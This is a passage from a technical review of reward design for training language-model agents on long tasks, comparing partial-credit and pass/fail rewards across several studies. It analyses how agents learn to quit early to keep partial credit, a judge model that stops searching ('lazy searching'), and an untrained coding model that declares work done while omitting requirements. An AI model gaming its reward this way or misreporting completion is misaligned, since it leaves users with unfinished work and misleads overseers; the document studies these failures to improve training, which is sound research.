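Suppose that when the first agent submits at 0.6, the other three rollouts stand at 0.2, 0.2 and 0, and later reach 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. The four rollouts then gain 0, 0.2, 0 and 0.2 from that turn on, an average of 0.1. The first agent's gain is 0.1 below this average before the 0.25 weighting, so the update discourages submitting even though that rollout has the highest final score. If the other agents had then damaged their work, the update would have encouraged stopping.

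Not every method with turn-by-turn credit has this effect. Ma and colleagues add a turn-level advantage to an advantage for the whole rollout. In this example, the quitter's decision to stop would still get an advantage above +1, because the rollout's high final score also counts toward it.

### Shaping that leaves the best behaviour unchanged

Reward shaping adds extra rewards to guide an agent towards its goal, but the agent may learn to collect these rewards instead of reaching the goal. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give an example from a simulated bicycle. The designers rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting the reward each time it headed towards the goal.

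Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of shaping that avoids this problem. The designer assigns a number, called a potential, to every state. Each step then earns an extra reward of

discount factor × potential of the new state − potential of the old state

By the theorem, a policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) is optimal with the extra rewards if and only if it is optimal without them. Ng and colleagues also showed that no other form of shaping can guarantee this without further assumptions about the environment. If the bicycle's potential rises as it approaches the goal, riding away loses as much reward as riding back gains, so without discounting the extra rewards from a full circle sum to zero.

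For a run that ends, the guarantee depends on the potential of the final state. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows why by adding up the rewards. Without discounting, the intermediate potentials cancel and leave:

total with shaping = original total + final potential − initial potential

The initial potential is the same for every run from a given starting state, so it can't affect which actions are best. The final potential depends on what the agent did, so the designer has to set it to zero wherever a run ends to preserve the original optimal policies.

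Grześ illustrates the problem with two end states. One has a real reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has a real reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. If the starting potential is zero and there is no discounting, the shaped totals are 110 and 1,000, so the agent learns to prefer the end state with no real reward. The same condition applies when a time limit cuts off a run, because the run's last state is also an end state.

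A language-model agent that can submit its work at any turn can end its run in almost any state. The theorem therefore requires the designer to take back all progress credit when the run ends. In the warehouse example, attempt A would lose its 0.625 of progress credit when it stopped, leaving a total of 0. An agent that finishes the task also loses its progress credit at the end but keeps the reward of 1 for passing. Each rollout's total is then the same as under a pass/fail reward.

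Taking back the partial credit when a rollout ends removes the extra incentive to stop early, but a group of rollouts that all fail once again provides no training signal. Algorithms that learn a separate value for each state can still benefit from the intermediate rewards, but methods that give each rollout a single score can't, so Hu and colleagues keep the final potential.

### How far the mixed reward can favour the wrong policy

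Hu and colleagues knowingly give up the theorem's guarantee. Any pass still scores higher than any failure, so a policy that always passes is still best if the agent can follow it. Ma and colleagues also keep the final potential, with a weight of 0.5, and make a similar point about tasks that the agent can solve. But on a long task, an agent must often choose between policies that usually fail, and the mixed reward can rank these differently from a pass/fail reward.

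Suppose a policy passes with probability p, and its failed rollouts end with an average potential of f. A pass earns 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, so the policy's expected reward is

1.25p + 0.25(1 − p)f

Now compare policy 1, which passes with probability p₁, with policy 2, which has a higher pass probability, p₂. The mixed reward is most favourable to policy 1 if its failures end almost complete, with f close to 1, and the failures of policy 2 end with almost nothing, with f close to 0. In this extreme case, policy 1 earns 1.25p₁ + 0.25(1 − p₁), and policy 2 earns 1.25p₂. Policy 1 earns more only if

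p₂ − p₁ < 0.25(1 − p₁) ÷ 1.25

The right-hand side has a maximum of 0.2, when p₁ is 0. The mixed reward can therefore be higher on average for the less successful policy only if the pass rates differ by less than 20 percentage points.

If progress has weight w, the limit is w ÷ (1 + w), so the weight of 0.5 that Ma and colleagues use raises it to about 33 points. A reward equal to the fraction of work completed, with no bonus for a pass, has no useful limit. It gives a higher average score to a policy that always stops with 99% of the work done than to one that finishes 98% of the time and otherwise completes none of it.

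A limit of 20 points offers little protection on tasks that the agent rarely passes. The untrained 27-billion-parameter model passed 3.2% of Tev-Gym tasks, so a policy that never passes could still earn a higher mixed reward. This can happen even without an extreme difference in partial progress. Suppose one policy never passes but completes 60% of the work on average, while another sometimes passes and completes an average of 40% when it fails. The first policy earns a higher average reward unless the second passes more than about 4.3% of the time. The problem shrinks as agents improve, because the limit falls to 10 points if the less successful policy passes half the time.

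A smaller weight would also tighten the limit, to less than 5 points at a weight of 0.05. But when the algorithm divides by the spread of rewards, the weight has no effect in groups without a pass, so reducing it wouldn't stop the algorithm from favouring a good quitter in those groups.

Hu and colleagues used 0.25 in every run and didn't tune it. They argue that any harmful distortion would appear in their pass rates, which they compare with those of a pass/fail control trained on the same tasks. This comparison is a reasonable check on whether the agent finishes more work overall, but a weaker check on whether it stops early, because an agent could pass more tasks while giving up sooner on the ones it fails.

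### When a run reaches its limit

Many long runs end at a time or context limit, as most of the unresolved runs did in Li and colleagues' test. The reward for such runs affects whether an agent should submit early to be safe or keep working until the limit. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) points out that any method that cuts a rollout short must also specify how the incomplete run contributes to learning.

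In another illustrative case, an agent has completed three of five stages and can submit them now. If it continues, it has a 0.1 probability of completing both remaining stages and submitting, and a 0.4 probability of completing one more stage and submitting. With the remaining 0.5 probability, it completes one more stage but reaches the limit before submitting. Continuing carries no other penalty. The table shows the average reward for continuing under four ways of treating runs that reach the limit.

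| Treatment of runs that reach the limit | Fraction of stages (stopping earns 0.60) | Mixed reward (stopping earns 0.15) | Pass/fail (stopping earns 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score them zero | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Give credit for progress | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Exclude them from training | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Give a fixed penalty of −0.5 | 0.17 | −0.05 | −0.15 |

When the reward is the fraction of stages completed, scoring runs that hit the limit as zero makes it better to submit at once, because an agent that continues has an even chance of losing all its credit. If those runs receive credit for progress, continuing is better. Under a pass/fail reward, a zero at the limit gives the agent no incentive to submit unfinished work, since that work earns zero anyway. A fixed penalty of −0.5 at the limit makes stopping early better even under pass/fail, because the agent can avoid the penalty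 by submitting almost anything.

Scoring unfinished runs zero can also leave a group of runs with no training signal, because they all get the same score if none of them finishes. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) describes this for mathematics problems on which the token limit cuts off every answer.

Hu and colleagues give unsubmitted work its progress credit but no pass bonus. An agent that completes the warehouse but runs out of context before submitting it earns 0.25 instead of 1.25, so it has a strong reason to submit finished work. Incomplete work earns the same whether the agent submits it or runs out of context, so this rule gives the agent no reason to submit it early.

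A related approach estimates how valuable an incomplete run might have become. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) does this for search agents when the training system lacks the computing power to continue a run. Runs that reach the agent's own interaction limit still get the ordinary reward. The best of several scoring methods gave interrupted runs half their estimated value early in training and the full value later. According to the paper, halving the value may reduce the risk of rewarding incomplete work too much while the agent is still weak.

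Excluding runs that run out of context avoids penalising good work that was cut off. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) do this in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, where a coding agent's reward is the fraction of requested checks it passes, subject to a gate that protects existing behaviour. But exclusion gives the agent no signal to finish within its budget. It also removes the longest runs, so the agent learns mainly from tasks and methods that fit comfortably within the limit. Mehta and colleagues reduce this problem by allowing up to 262,144 tokens of context. Tev-Gym has a tighter budget, and its untrained 27-billion-parameter model ran out of context in 52% of rollouts, so exclusion would have removed more than half of the data.

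*RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to behave safely, gives every run that reaches the token limit a fixed reward of −0.5. It scores completed runs against a list of criteria, and an incomplete run doesn't provide enough evidence for a reliable score. This penalty suits tasks that the agent should always be able to finish within the limit. If a task may need all the available time, the penalty also discourages the agent from using it.

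An agent can respond to these incentives at the right time only if it can tell how much of its budget remains. Without a clock or a token count, it can learn a general habit of submitting earlier or later, but it can't learn to work until the last safe moment and then submit.

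## Do graded rewards produce more finished tasks?

Graded rewards sometimes lead agents to finish more tasks, but most of the gains are small or were measured on very few test tasks. Scores for partly finished work tend to improve more clearly.

To isolate the effect of the reward, researchers need to train copies of one model on the same tasks and change only the reward. They also need to count finished tasks, because a model trained on partial credit has an advantage on a test that gives partial credit. Three studies, on long computer tasks, machine-learning competitions and travel planning, come close to this design. Each has a control that rewards only full success or very high-quality work, but the training rollouts last minutes, not hours.

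### Long computer tasks

Hu and colleagues compared rewards by training Qwen3.5-9B, an open 9-billion-parameter model, on 264 of the smallest Tev-Gym tasks. They then tested it on 18 computing and mathematics tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a collection of long tasks written by experts. In one task, the agent has to work out from configuration files and logs why a payment service keeps crashing. The agent had up to 64 turns and attempted each task five times, so each version of the model produced 90 rollouts.

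All three graded versions in the table also reward a full pass. The main method rewards each increase in progress and compares each turn with the same turn in other rollouts.

| Reward used in training | Mean score | Share of rollouts that passed | Share of tasks passed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Pass/fail | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Increase in progress, main method | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
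| Increase in progress, compared across whole rollouts | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Current level of progress, paid every turn | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The untrained model and the model trained on pass/fail rewards each passed one of the 18 tasks, and passed it in all five attempts. The model trained with the main method also passed one task in all five attempts, and it passed a second task at least once. It therefore finished one more task than the other two models, a lead of about one rollout in 90.

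The mean score improved more clearly. All three graded versions scored 0.28 or 0.29, compared with 0.25 for pass/fail, which makes it less likely that the gain came from one lucky run. But the three runs used the same random seed and the same 18 tasks, and two of them finished no more tasks than the pass/fail model. Compared with the untrained model, the main method doubled the mean score on mathematics and science, from 0.07 to 0.14, but its score on coding and systems tasks fell from 0.59 to 0.56.

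In every run, the training system replaced groups that gave no learning signal until each update had eight that did, so a shortage of mixed groups doesn't explain why pass/fail training achieved so little. But under the pass/fail reward, only groups with a pass were kept, so that model probably learned mostly from the easiest tasks.

The experiment changed both what the grader counts and how credit is assigned to turns. Under the pass/fail reward, every turn of a rollout received the same advantage, while the graded versions gave each turn its own credit. No run gave partial credit for the final work as a single reward at the end, so the higher mean score could come from partial credit, from better timing of the credit, or from both.

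Hu and colleagues write that the advantage over pass/fail widens at 27 billion parameters, but they ran this set of comparisons only at 9 billion because of limited resources. Their results for larger models compare trained with untrained versions:

- On the same 18 tasks, the 27-billion-parameter model passed five at least once after training, up from three. Both of the extra tasks were in mathematics and science.
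- On subsets of Terminal-Bench 3.0 and 4.0, two tests of command-line work with tasks estimated to take an expert eight hours, its pass rate rose from 9% to 14% and from 4% to 10%.
- A 320-billion-parameter model improved from 20% to 27% and from 29% to 37% on the same subsets. The share of tasks it passed at least once in five attempts rose only from 50% to 55% on the first and stayed at 56% on the second, so it mainly became more reliable on tasks it could already do.

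These gains combine the effects of new training tasks, extra practice and the graded reward. The 9-billion-parameter comparison suggests that practice with a pass/fail reward adds little at that size. That may not hold for larger models, which pass more often and so get more signal from a pass/fail reward.

### Machine-learning competitions

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, report a much larger relative gain. Their agents work on tasks like those on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. The agent receives a dataset, writes a program that trains a predictive model, and saves the predictions in a file. It can run the program, look at the score and try to improve it. Entries near the top of a competition's leaderboard earn bronze, silver or gold medals.

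Training on real competitions is slow because their datasets are large. Programs took an average of 196 seconds to run on the original tasks. The researchers therefore generated 848 synthetic tasks with 50 to 200 data samples each, which cut the average to 14 seconds. The agent had up to 20 turns, and each program could run for at most 90 seconds, so a rollout included at most 30 minutes of program execution. The test used 22 real competition tasks, on which a single program could run for up to four hours.

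The milestone reward depends on how good the final predictions are. It adds up these amounts:

- 0.1 for format, in proportion to the share of steps in which the agent puts its reasoning inside the required tags
- 0.3 for a valid predictions file
- 0.1 for beating the median entry
- 0.2 for reaching the bronze threshold
- 0.2 for reaching the silver threshold
- 0.1 for reaching the gold threshold

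The control pays the same 0.1 for format and 0.9 for reaching gold. In one synthetic task, the agent classifies road damage in blurred images, and the thresholds are 0.55 for silver and 0.68 for gold. A perfectly formatted submission that scores 0.60 earns 0.9 under the milestone reward and 0.1 under the control. A valid file that scores below the median earns 0.4 under the milestone reward and 0.1 under the control.

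Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with each reward. They report percentages, which the table converts into numbers of tasks.

| Model | Outcome, out of 22 tasks | Untrained | Gold-only control | Milestone reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | Any medal | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| | Above the median | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| | Valid file | 15 | 13 | 14 |
| 14 billion | Any medal | 4 | 4 | 5 |
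| | Above the median | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| | Valid file | 16 | 17 | 17 |
| 30 billion | Any medal | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| | Above the median | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| | Valid file | 15 | 19 | 22 |

The largest model earned medals on 27.3% of tasks with the milestone reward and 13.6% with the control, a difference of three tasks with one attempt per task. If the two versions were equally good and disagreed on only three tasks, all three would favour the same version a quarter of the time. The milestone version of this model also did better on other measures, producing a valid file on every task and beating the median twice as often as the control. At 14 billion parameters, the milestone version won one more medal but beat the median on one task fewer.

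The control is also stricter than an ordinary pass/fail reward. Beyond the format credit, it rewards only gold medals, while the main test counts any medal as a success. A reward of 1 for any medal would make the comparison fairer and give the agent successes to learn from more often. The milestone versions won four gold medals to the control's two at 8 billion parameters, three to three at 14 billion, and three to one at 30 billion.

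The format credit also causes a problem for the control. When no rollout in a group reaches gold, the rewards differ only in formatting, so the update just teaches the model to use the right tags. Each group had only four rollouts, so if an agent reached gold 10% of the time, about two-thirds of groups would contain no gold.

This may be why the control won no more medals than the untrained models. Zhou and colleagues say the control models regressed, but at every size their medal rate equals the untrained model's. For the untrained 14-billion-parameter model, the separate bronze, silver and gold rates add up to six tasks, but the overall medal rate corresponds to four. The overall rate is more plausible because the model beat the median on only four tasks.

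Agent software affects the results about as much as the reward does. The researchers also tested some models with AIDE and AIRA, two other frameworks that organise how an agent writes and improves its programs. The untrained 14-billion-parameter model won six medals with AIDE and two with AIRA. The 30-billion-parameter model won three medals with AIDE both before and after milestone training, while with AIRA it won four before and six after. These tests did not include the gold-only models, so the milestone reward's advantage over its control was shown with only one framework.

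### Travel planning

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test with a true pass/fail control. The agents work in TravelPlanner, a simulated travel agency. A typical hard request is for a seven-day trip for two from Albuquerque to three cities in Texas, with a budget of $5,000, no flights and rooms where smoking is allowed. The agent searches a local database of flights, restaurants, attractions and accommodation, then writes an itinerary.

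A plan counts as a success only if it satisfies eight commonsense rules and every hard constraint. The rules include visiting cities in a reasonable order and not repeating restaurants, and the constraints include the budget and the traveller's stated preferences. These tasks are far shorter than those in Tev-Gym. The successful examples that the researchers collected from a stronger model averaged 9.2 tool calls and 10,300 tokens.

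The researchers took Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and first trained them to imitate 1,198 of those successful examples. They then applied reinforcement learning on 1,000 requests of mixed difficulty, with groups of eight rollouts, and changed only the reward:

- The dense reward adds together the fraction of checks passed in each category and whether the plan fully satisfies each category.
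- The semi-sparse reward pays one point for satisfying all the commonsense rules, one for meeting all the hard constraints, and one for doing both.
- The success-only reward pays one point for a plan that passes everything.
- The dense-to-sparse schedule begins with the dense reward and changes to success-only during training.

A plan that follows seven of the eight commonsense rules and meets every hard constraint receives 2.875 under the dense reward, with 7/8 for the commonsense checks and 2 for the hard constraints. The same plan receives 1 under the semi-sparse reward and 0 under the success-only reward.

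The table gives the success rate on 1,000 test requests.

| Training | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% |
| Dense | 33.1% | 47.0% | 62.8% |
| Semi-sparse | 30.1% | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Success-only | 33.8% | 46.6% | 60.9% |
| Dense-to-sparse | 34.9% | 49.9% | 57.0% |

Reinforcement learning raised the success rate to at least 2.9 times the imitation-only rate for every reward and model size. The choice of reward mattered much less. The best graded reward at each size beat success-only training by 1.1 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 3.3 at 3 billion and 1.9 at 7 billion. Success-only training ranked second at the smallest and largest sizes and last at 3 billion, where it trailed the dense reward by 0.4 points.

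If we treat each model's 1,000 results as an independent sample, two equally good models could easily differ by about four points. The comparison with the best alternative also favours graded rewards, because that alternative is the highest of three results, chosen after the fact. Wu and colleagues conclude that rewards based only on success are suboptimal and insufficient for long tasks. Their results support the weaker conclusion that success-only training came close to the best result every time without ever achieving it.

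Graded rewards did improve parts of the plans. At 7 billion parameters, 89.8% of the semi-sparse model's plans satisfied every commonsense rule, compared with 78.3% of the success-only model's. But fewer of its plans satisfied all the hard constraints (60.0% against 64.0%), and it completed slightly fewer plans overall, because many of the improved plans still broke another requirement. The dense reward improved both categories at this size and raised complete success by 1.9 points.

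At 1.5 billion parameters, changing the training algorithm had a larger effect than changing the reward. With the semi-sparse reward, GRPO reached 30.1%, while two variants that sample or select rollouts differently reached 36.9% and 37.5%. That gap of about seven points is wider than the spread between all four rewards at that size. The variants lost their advantage on the larger models, so the best reward for one algorithm and model size may not be the best for another.

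### What happened on unfamiliar tasks

A reward can also affect how well an agent performs on tasks it was not trained on. Wu and colleagues tested the travel-planning models on seven sets of factual questions, with a Wikipedia search engine as the only tool. The table shows average accuracy.

| Training | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 11.5% | 30.7% | 41.9% |
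| Dense | 24.3% | 31.6% | 36.7% |
| Semi-sparse | 25.6% | 34.2% | 42.9% |
| Success-only | 21.8% | 31.6% | 38.7% |
| Dense-to-sparse | 16.9% | 35.0% | 41.1% |

The 7-billion-parameter model produced its best travel plans when trained with the dense reward, but its accuracy on unfamiliar questions was also at its lowest, 5.2 points below the model trained only by imitation. The researchers attribute this drop to overfitting, because a reward with many task-specific parts can teach habits that suit only travel planning. However, success-only training also lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 3.2 points, so the number of graded parts cannot fully explain the drop.

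The semi-sparse reward was the most consistent. It ranked first at two sizes and second at the other, and it never did worse than imitation alone. It gives credit for two broad goals and lets the agent decide how to reach them, which may make it less likely to teach narrow habits. The questions require only searching and answering, so results on them are weak evidence of whether these agents would finish unfamiliar long tasks.

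### Starting with partial credit and ending with pass/fail

The dense-to-sparse schedule is meant to combine the benefits of both rewards. It gives partial credit while full successes are rare, then switches to pass/fail once they are more common. The switch also removes any incentive for the agent to settle for an incomplete plan.

Wu and colleagues took the idea from Planner-R1, an earlier method for training travel-planning agents. In their experiment, the schedule gave the highest success rate at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and the lowest at 7 billion. They suggest that small models need the early guidance, while the largest can use detailed feedback directly and does worse when it is removed.

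This explanation fits the results, but chance could also explain them. The schedule beat success-only training by 1.1 points at the smallest model size and 3.3 at the middle size, then trailed it by 3.9 at the largest. Each figure comes from one trained model, so repeated training runs are needed to confirm that the reversal depends on model size. The results on unfamiliar questions also follow a different pattern, with the schedule the worst of the four rewards for the smallest model and the best for the middle one.

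The schedule also depends on having tasks of suitable difficulty. The researchers used it to train the 3-billion-parameter model separately on four sets of 1,000 requests. Success on the full test was 45.3% after training on easy requests only, 41.1% after medium ones, 25.9% after hard ones and 49.9% after a mixture. The model trained only on hard requests satisfied all the commonsense rules in 48.4% of its plans, compared with 83.0% for the mixture. It had received partial credit for those rules early in training, so partial credit did not make up for the lack of easier tasks.

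Replacing a pass/fail reward changed the 3-billion-parameter model's success rate by at most 3.3 points, while replacing hard requests with a mixture of difficulties raised it by 24 points. If an agent almost never finishes any of the long tasks in its training set, adding shorter or simpler ones may help more than redesigning the reward.

### Where the gains appear

How often the model succeeds before training explains part of the pattern. In the mathematics experiments by Fu and colleagues, the graded reward helped only on the longer problems, which the untrained model rarely solved. The AppWorld agents in *Explore More, Drift Less* started with a higher pass rate, and partial credit did not help them.

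But the smallest travel-planning model started at only 6.9%, and success-only training still raised it to 33.8%, slightly higher than the dense reward did. This is likely because the requests varied in difficulty. An agent that averages 6.9% may still complete the easy requests fairly often and learn skills from them that it later uses on harder ones. The longest mathematics problems all required many steps, so they offered no such starting point. The average pass rate is therefore a poor guide by itself, and designers also need to know whether the agent already completes some of the tasks fairly often.

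Graded rewards made almost no difference to the number of finished tasks in the Tev-Gym comparison, although its long tasks and rare passes should strongly favour them. The test may be too hard to show a difference. Even GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models available, passed only five of the 18 tasks, so a 9-billion-parameter model could improve a good deal without finishing any more of them. Hu and colleagues also tested the graded 9-billion-parameter model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 less demanding tasks, and its pass rate rose from 17.8% to 22.7%. They report no result there for the pass/fail model, and running it on those tasks would give a far more informative comparison without any new training.

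The results also tend to favor the kind of reward each paper argued for. Hu and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues, and Fu and colleagues each proposed a graded reward and found that it beat their control, at least on the harder tasks. *Explore More, Drift Less* argued for pass/fail and found it slightly better. Wu and colleagues compared existing kinds of reward, with no new one to promote, and found almost no difference. This doesn't mean that any of the results are wrong, but researchers usually spend more effort on making their own method work than on improving the control. With one training run per reward, a small advantage could come from that extra effort or from chance.

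The table summarizes the comparisons. For travel planning, it uses the dense reward at every model size to avoid picking the best graded reward separately for each one.

| Study and model size | Length of training tasks | Test | Graded reward | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, 9 billion | Minutes, up to 64 tool calls | 18 tasks, five attempts each | 7% passed | 6% (pass/fail) |
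| Zhou and colleagues, 8 billion | Up to 20 turns and 30 minutes of program execution | 22 tasks, one attempt each | 23% won a medal | 14% (gold-only) |
| Zhou and colleagues, 14 billion | Same | Same | 23% | 18% (gold-only) |
| Zhou and colleagues, 30 billion | Same | Same | 27% | 14% (gold-only) |
| Wu and colleagues, 1.5 billion | About nine tool calls | 1,000 requests | 33.1% succeeded | 33.8% (pass/fail) |
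| Wu and colleagues, 3 billion | Same | Same | 47.0% | 46.6% (pass/fail) |
| Wu and colleagues, 7 billion | Same | Same | 62.8% | 60.9% (pass/fail) |
| *Explore More, Drift Less*, 14 billion | About 42 turns, under half an hour | 168 AppWorld tasks | 1.8 points lower than control | Pass/fail |
| Fu and colleagues, 8-step problems | About 4,000 tokens | Mathematical word problems | 65% solved | 68% (outcome-only) |
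| Fu and colleagues, 24-step problems | About 4,000 tokens | Mathematical word problems | 19% solved | 9% (outcome-only) |

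## Do agents trained on graded rewards keep working or hand back sooner?

The main training comparisons don't test this directly. A direct test would train copies of one model with different rewards, give them tasks that take hours, and count how often each copy hands back unfinished work with time to spare. Hu and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues all varied the reward, but they mainly measured scores and finished tasks. Li and colleagues counted early exits, but only in already-trained models.

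The indirect evidence doesn't support a general rule that graded rewards make agents quit. In one experiment, outcome-only training made an agent skip necessary work. In another, a badly designed graded reward made runs longer without increasing the number of tasks finished. A large coding model trained on partial credit took fewer steps and finished more tasks than before.

### A judge that stopped looking things up

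The clearest comparison of effort under different rewards uses a much shorter task. In *OPENREWARD*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to judge which of two long answers to a question is better. The model can search Wikipedia, a collection of scientific papers or a medical database before it decides. They trained it using GRPO, with five rollouts per group and about 27,000 pairs of answers.

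The standard reward gives 1 for a right verdict and, only if the verdict is right, up to 0.5 more for choosing suitable search tools. The researchers compared it with a reward based only on the verdict and one that gives credit for the tools regardless of the verdict.

| What the judge does | Outcome only | Gated tool credit | Ungated tool credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, suitable searches | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
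| Right verdict, no credited search | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong verdict, suitable searches | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Wrong verdict, no credited search | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the outcome-only reward, the judge avoided its search tools, wrote shorter responses and performed noticeably worse. The researchers call this "lazy searching". With ungated credit, the judge searched too much in both training and testing. Neither problem occurred with the gated reward.

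The researchers show these differences as training curves. In this comparison, they give accuracies for only two gated versions, 86.9% with the standard tool credit and 89.6% with twice as much. The difference is not statistically significant. In their main results, the standard version scores 91.3% on the same three test sets, so gaps of a few points between runs mean little here.

RM-R1, a judge without tools, reached 68.0% accuracy after further training on the same pairs, 23 points below the judge that searches. This suggests that a judge that stops searching can lose a lot of accuracy. The comparison is rough because RM-R1 also had different training beforehand, so it can't replace an accuracy figure for the outcome-only version.

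A reward for right verdicts can discourage the searches that lead to them, probably because a guess between two answers is right half the time, so a quick verdict often earns the full reward. Searching earns more than guessing only once the model has learned to search well. When Hu, Shi and colleagues gave search tools to four commercial models without training them for the task, average accuracy rose by only 2 to 9 points. A small model that searches badly at first could therefore settle on quick verdicts before it learns to search well.

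This shortcut doesn't work on most long tasks. An agent that lists the input files and quits has almost no chance of producing a working data warehouse, so an outcome-only reward gives it no reason to prefer quitting. But an outcome-only reward can teach an agent to skip a long investigation if it ends in a short answer the agent could guess, such as which of two services caused a crash, or if the verifier is weak enough to pass careless work.

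The gate is also harder to use on long tasks. If the judge is right half the time, only about 3% of groups of five contain no right verdict, so the gate rarely removes all the tool credit from a group. If an agent passes only 5% of the time, 77% of groups of five would contain no pass. A gate that requires complete success would remove the graded signal from those groups, which are the ones that need it.

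### Paying for the level and paying for the change

Hu and colleagues saw something similar to over-searching in Tev-Gym. With their additive reward, which gives the agent credit after every turn for its current level of progress, rollouts were longer and often ended without a submission.

To see why, suppose two agents work on the same warehouse. At turn 20, agent A has completed half the work and lists the tables again without changing anything. Agent B has completed only 20%, but it spends the turn finding out why its records contain duplicates. On the next turn it fixes the fault, which raises its progress to 60%. Neither agent makes further progress.

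| Credit for turn 20 | Agent A lists its tables | Agent B finds the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for the current level | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Compared with the average of the two | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| Sum of progress still to come | 0 | 0.40 |
| Compared with the average of the two | −0.20 | +0.20 |

Rewarding each turn for the current level encourages A's idle turn and discourages B's useful one, because A's level still reflects its earlier work. If each turn is instead credited with the progress still to come, the update favours B. The real groups had 24 rollouts and the reward also included a bonus for passing, but the same comparison applies.

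In the additive version, each turn was credited only with its own reward, so the bonus for submitting a correct solution reached only the final turn. Submitting unfinished work also earned the same reward as idling for another turn at the same level of progress. The agent therefore had little incentive to work towards a submission, which fits the increase in runs that ended without one.

The main method rewards changes in progress and also passes credit back to earlier turns, so the comparison can't show which difference kept its rollouts shorter. Rewarding the level of progress while also passing credit back might lengthen runs even more, because an early turn would then receive credit for every later reward, including those for idle turns.

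The longer runs finished no more work than the pass/fail control, and their average best score in five attempts was 0.35, compared with 0.40 for the main method. They were probably not far longer, because a training step took 9.7 GPU-hours instead of 9.0, although other factors also affect that time. Training rollouts were limited to 64 tool calls, so the experiment didn't test how much longer the runs would get on tasks that allow hundreds.

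A long run can also fail because the agent keeps working on the wrong thing. Hu and colleagues describe two such failures by their untrained 27-billion-parameter model, which scored 0 on both tasks. Both were mathematical tasks that required an output file. In one, the agent had to write a program that finds the shortest route through up to 35 cities. It had a working method by step 58 but kept trying to improve it and never wrote the file. In the other, it listed the required mathematical groups correctly, then spent its remaining turns on a program to check the list.

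After training with the graded reward, the model wrote the file and scored 1 on both tasks. On the route task it wrote the file before checking it, so running out of turns during the checks would not have lowered its score. Hu and colleagues picked these examples from tasks on which the trained model did better, so they show a change in behaviour but not how common it was. The examples also don't show how a model trained with a pass/fail reward would have behaved.

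### Fewer steps and more finished tasks

The strongest sign that partial credit can help agents finish tasks comes from Mehta and colleagues, who trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They trained it on 1,700 tasks written by experts. In 1,000 of them, the agent changed an existing code repository, and in the other 700 it produced a file or a working system from the command line.

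The reward was the fraction of requested checks passed, with no bonus for passing all of them, and it fell to zero if the agent broke existing behaviour in a repository. This type of reward gives an agent the most incentive to stop early if it expects to damage its work.

The model nevertheless finished more tasks on all six tests:

| Test | Tasks | Passed before training | Passed after training |
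|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% |

SWE-Marathon is the test closest to multi-hour work. The agent must build complete systems, such as a copy of an existing software product, with time limits of up to 10 hours. Some of the tasks would take an expert an estimated 400 hours. No training task was that long, yet the number of tasks passed rose from one to five out of 20. With one attempt per task, four extra passes could easily be luck, and Mehta and colleagues don't list this gain among those that are statistically significant on their own. The combined gain across the tests is much harder to attribute to chance.

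The trained model's median number of steps also fell, from 150 to 98 on DeepSWE, where the agent adds new features to existing software, and from 102 to 78 on Terminal-Bench 3. The model doesn't seem to have learned to quit early, because the DeepSWE step counts come from the researchers' own runs, in which the number of finished tasks rose from 30 to 49.

The untrained model's failures help to explain this. In its failed runs on DeepSWE, it usually built most of the feature, left out one or two requirements and declared the job done. The median failed run passed 86% of the target tests, and 59% of failed runs passed at least 80%. In 84% of failed runs, it kept all existing behaviour intact.

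In one task with 20 listed requirements, the model had to put two functions inside a particular software component. Before training, it wrote both but put them outside the component, so it failed 16 of 137 tests. After training, it put them in the right place and passed all 137. In another task, the model had to support two ways of writing a function but handled only one, and every test it wrote used only that one.

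In some cases the trained model did more work than the task required. One SWE-Marathon task was to write a program that decompresses files, but the system had no tool for producing compressed files to test it on. The model wrote its own compressor, then checked that its decompressor could recover the original files. This was the best available way to check the result, though it might look like padding to someone who saw only the step count.

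A step count therefore can't measure persistence. An agent may take many steps because it keeps going after setbacks or because it repeats itself, and few because it gives up or because it makes fewer mistakes. At a minimum, researchers need to report step counts separately for passed and failed runs, and to say whether the agent itself ended each failed run. Mehta and colleagues give one median for all runs. The trained model still failed 64 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks, and it may have given up sooner on some of them.

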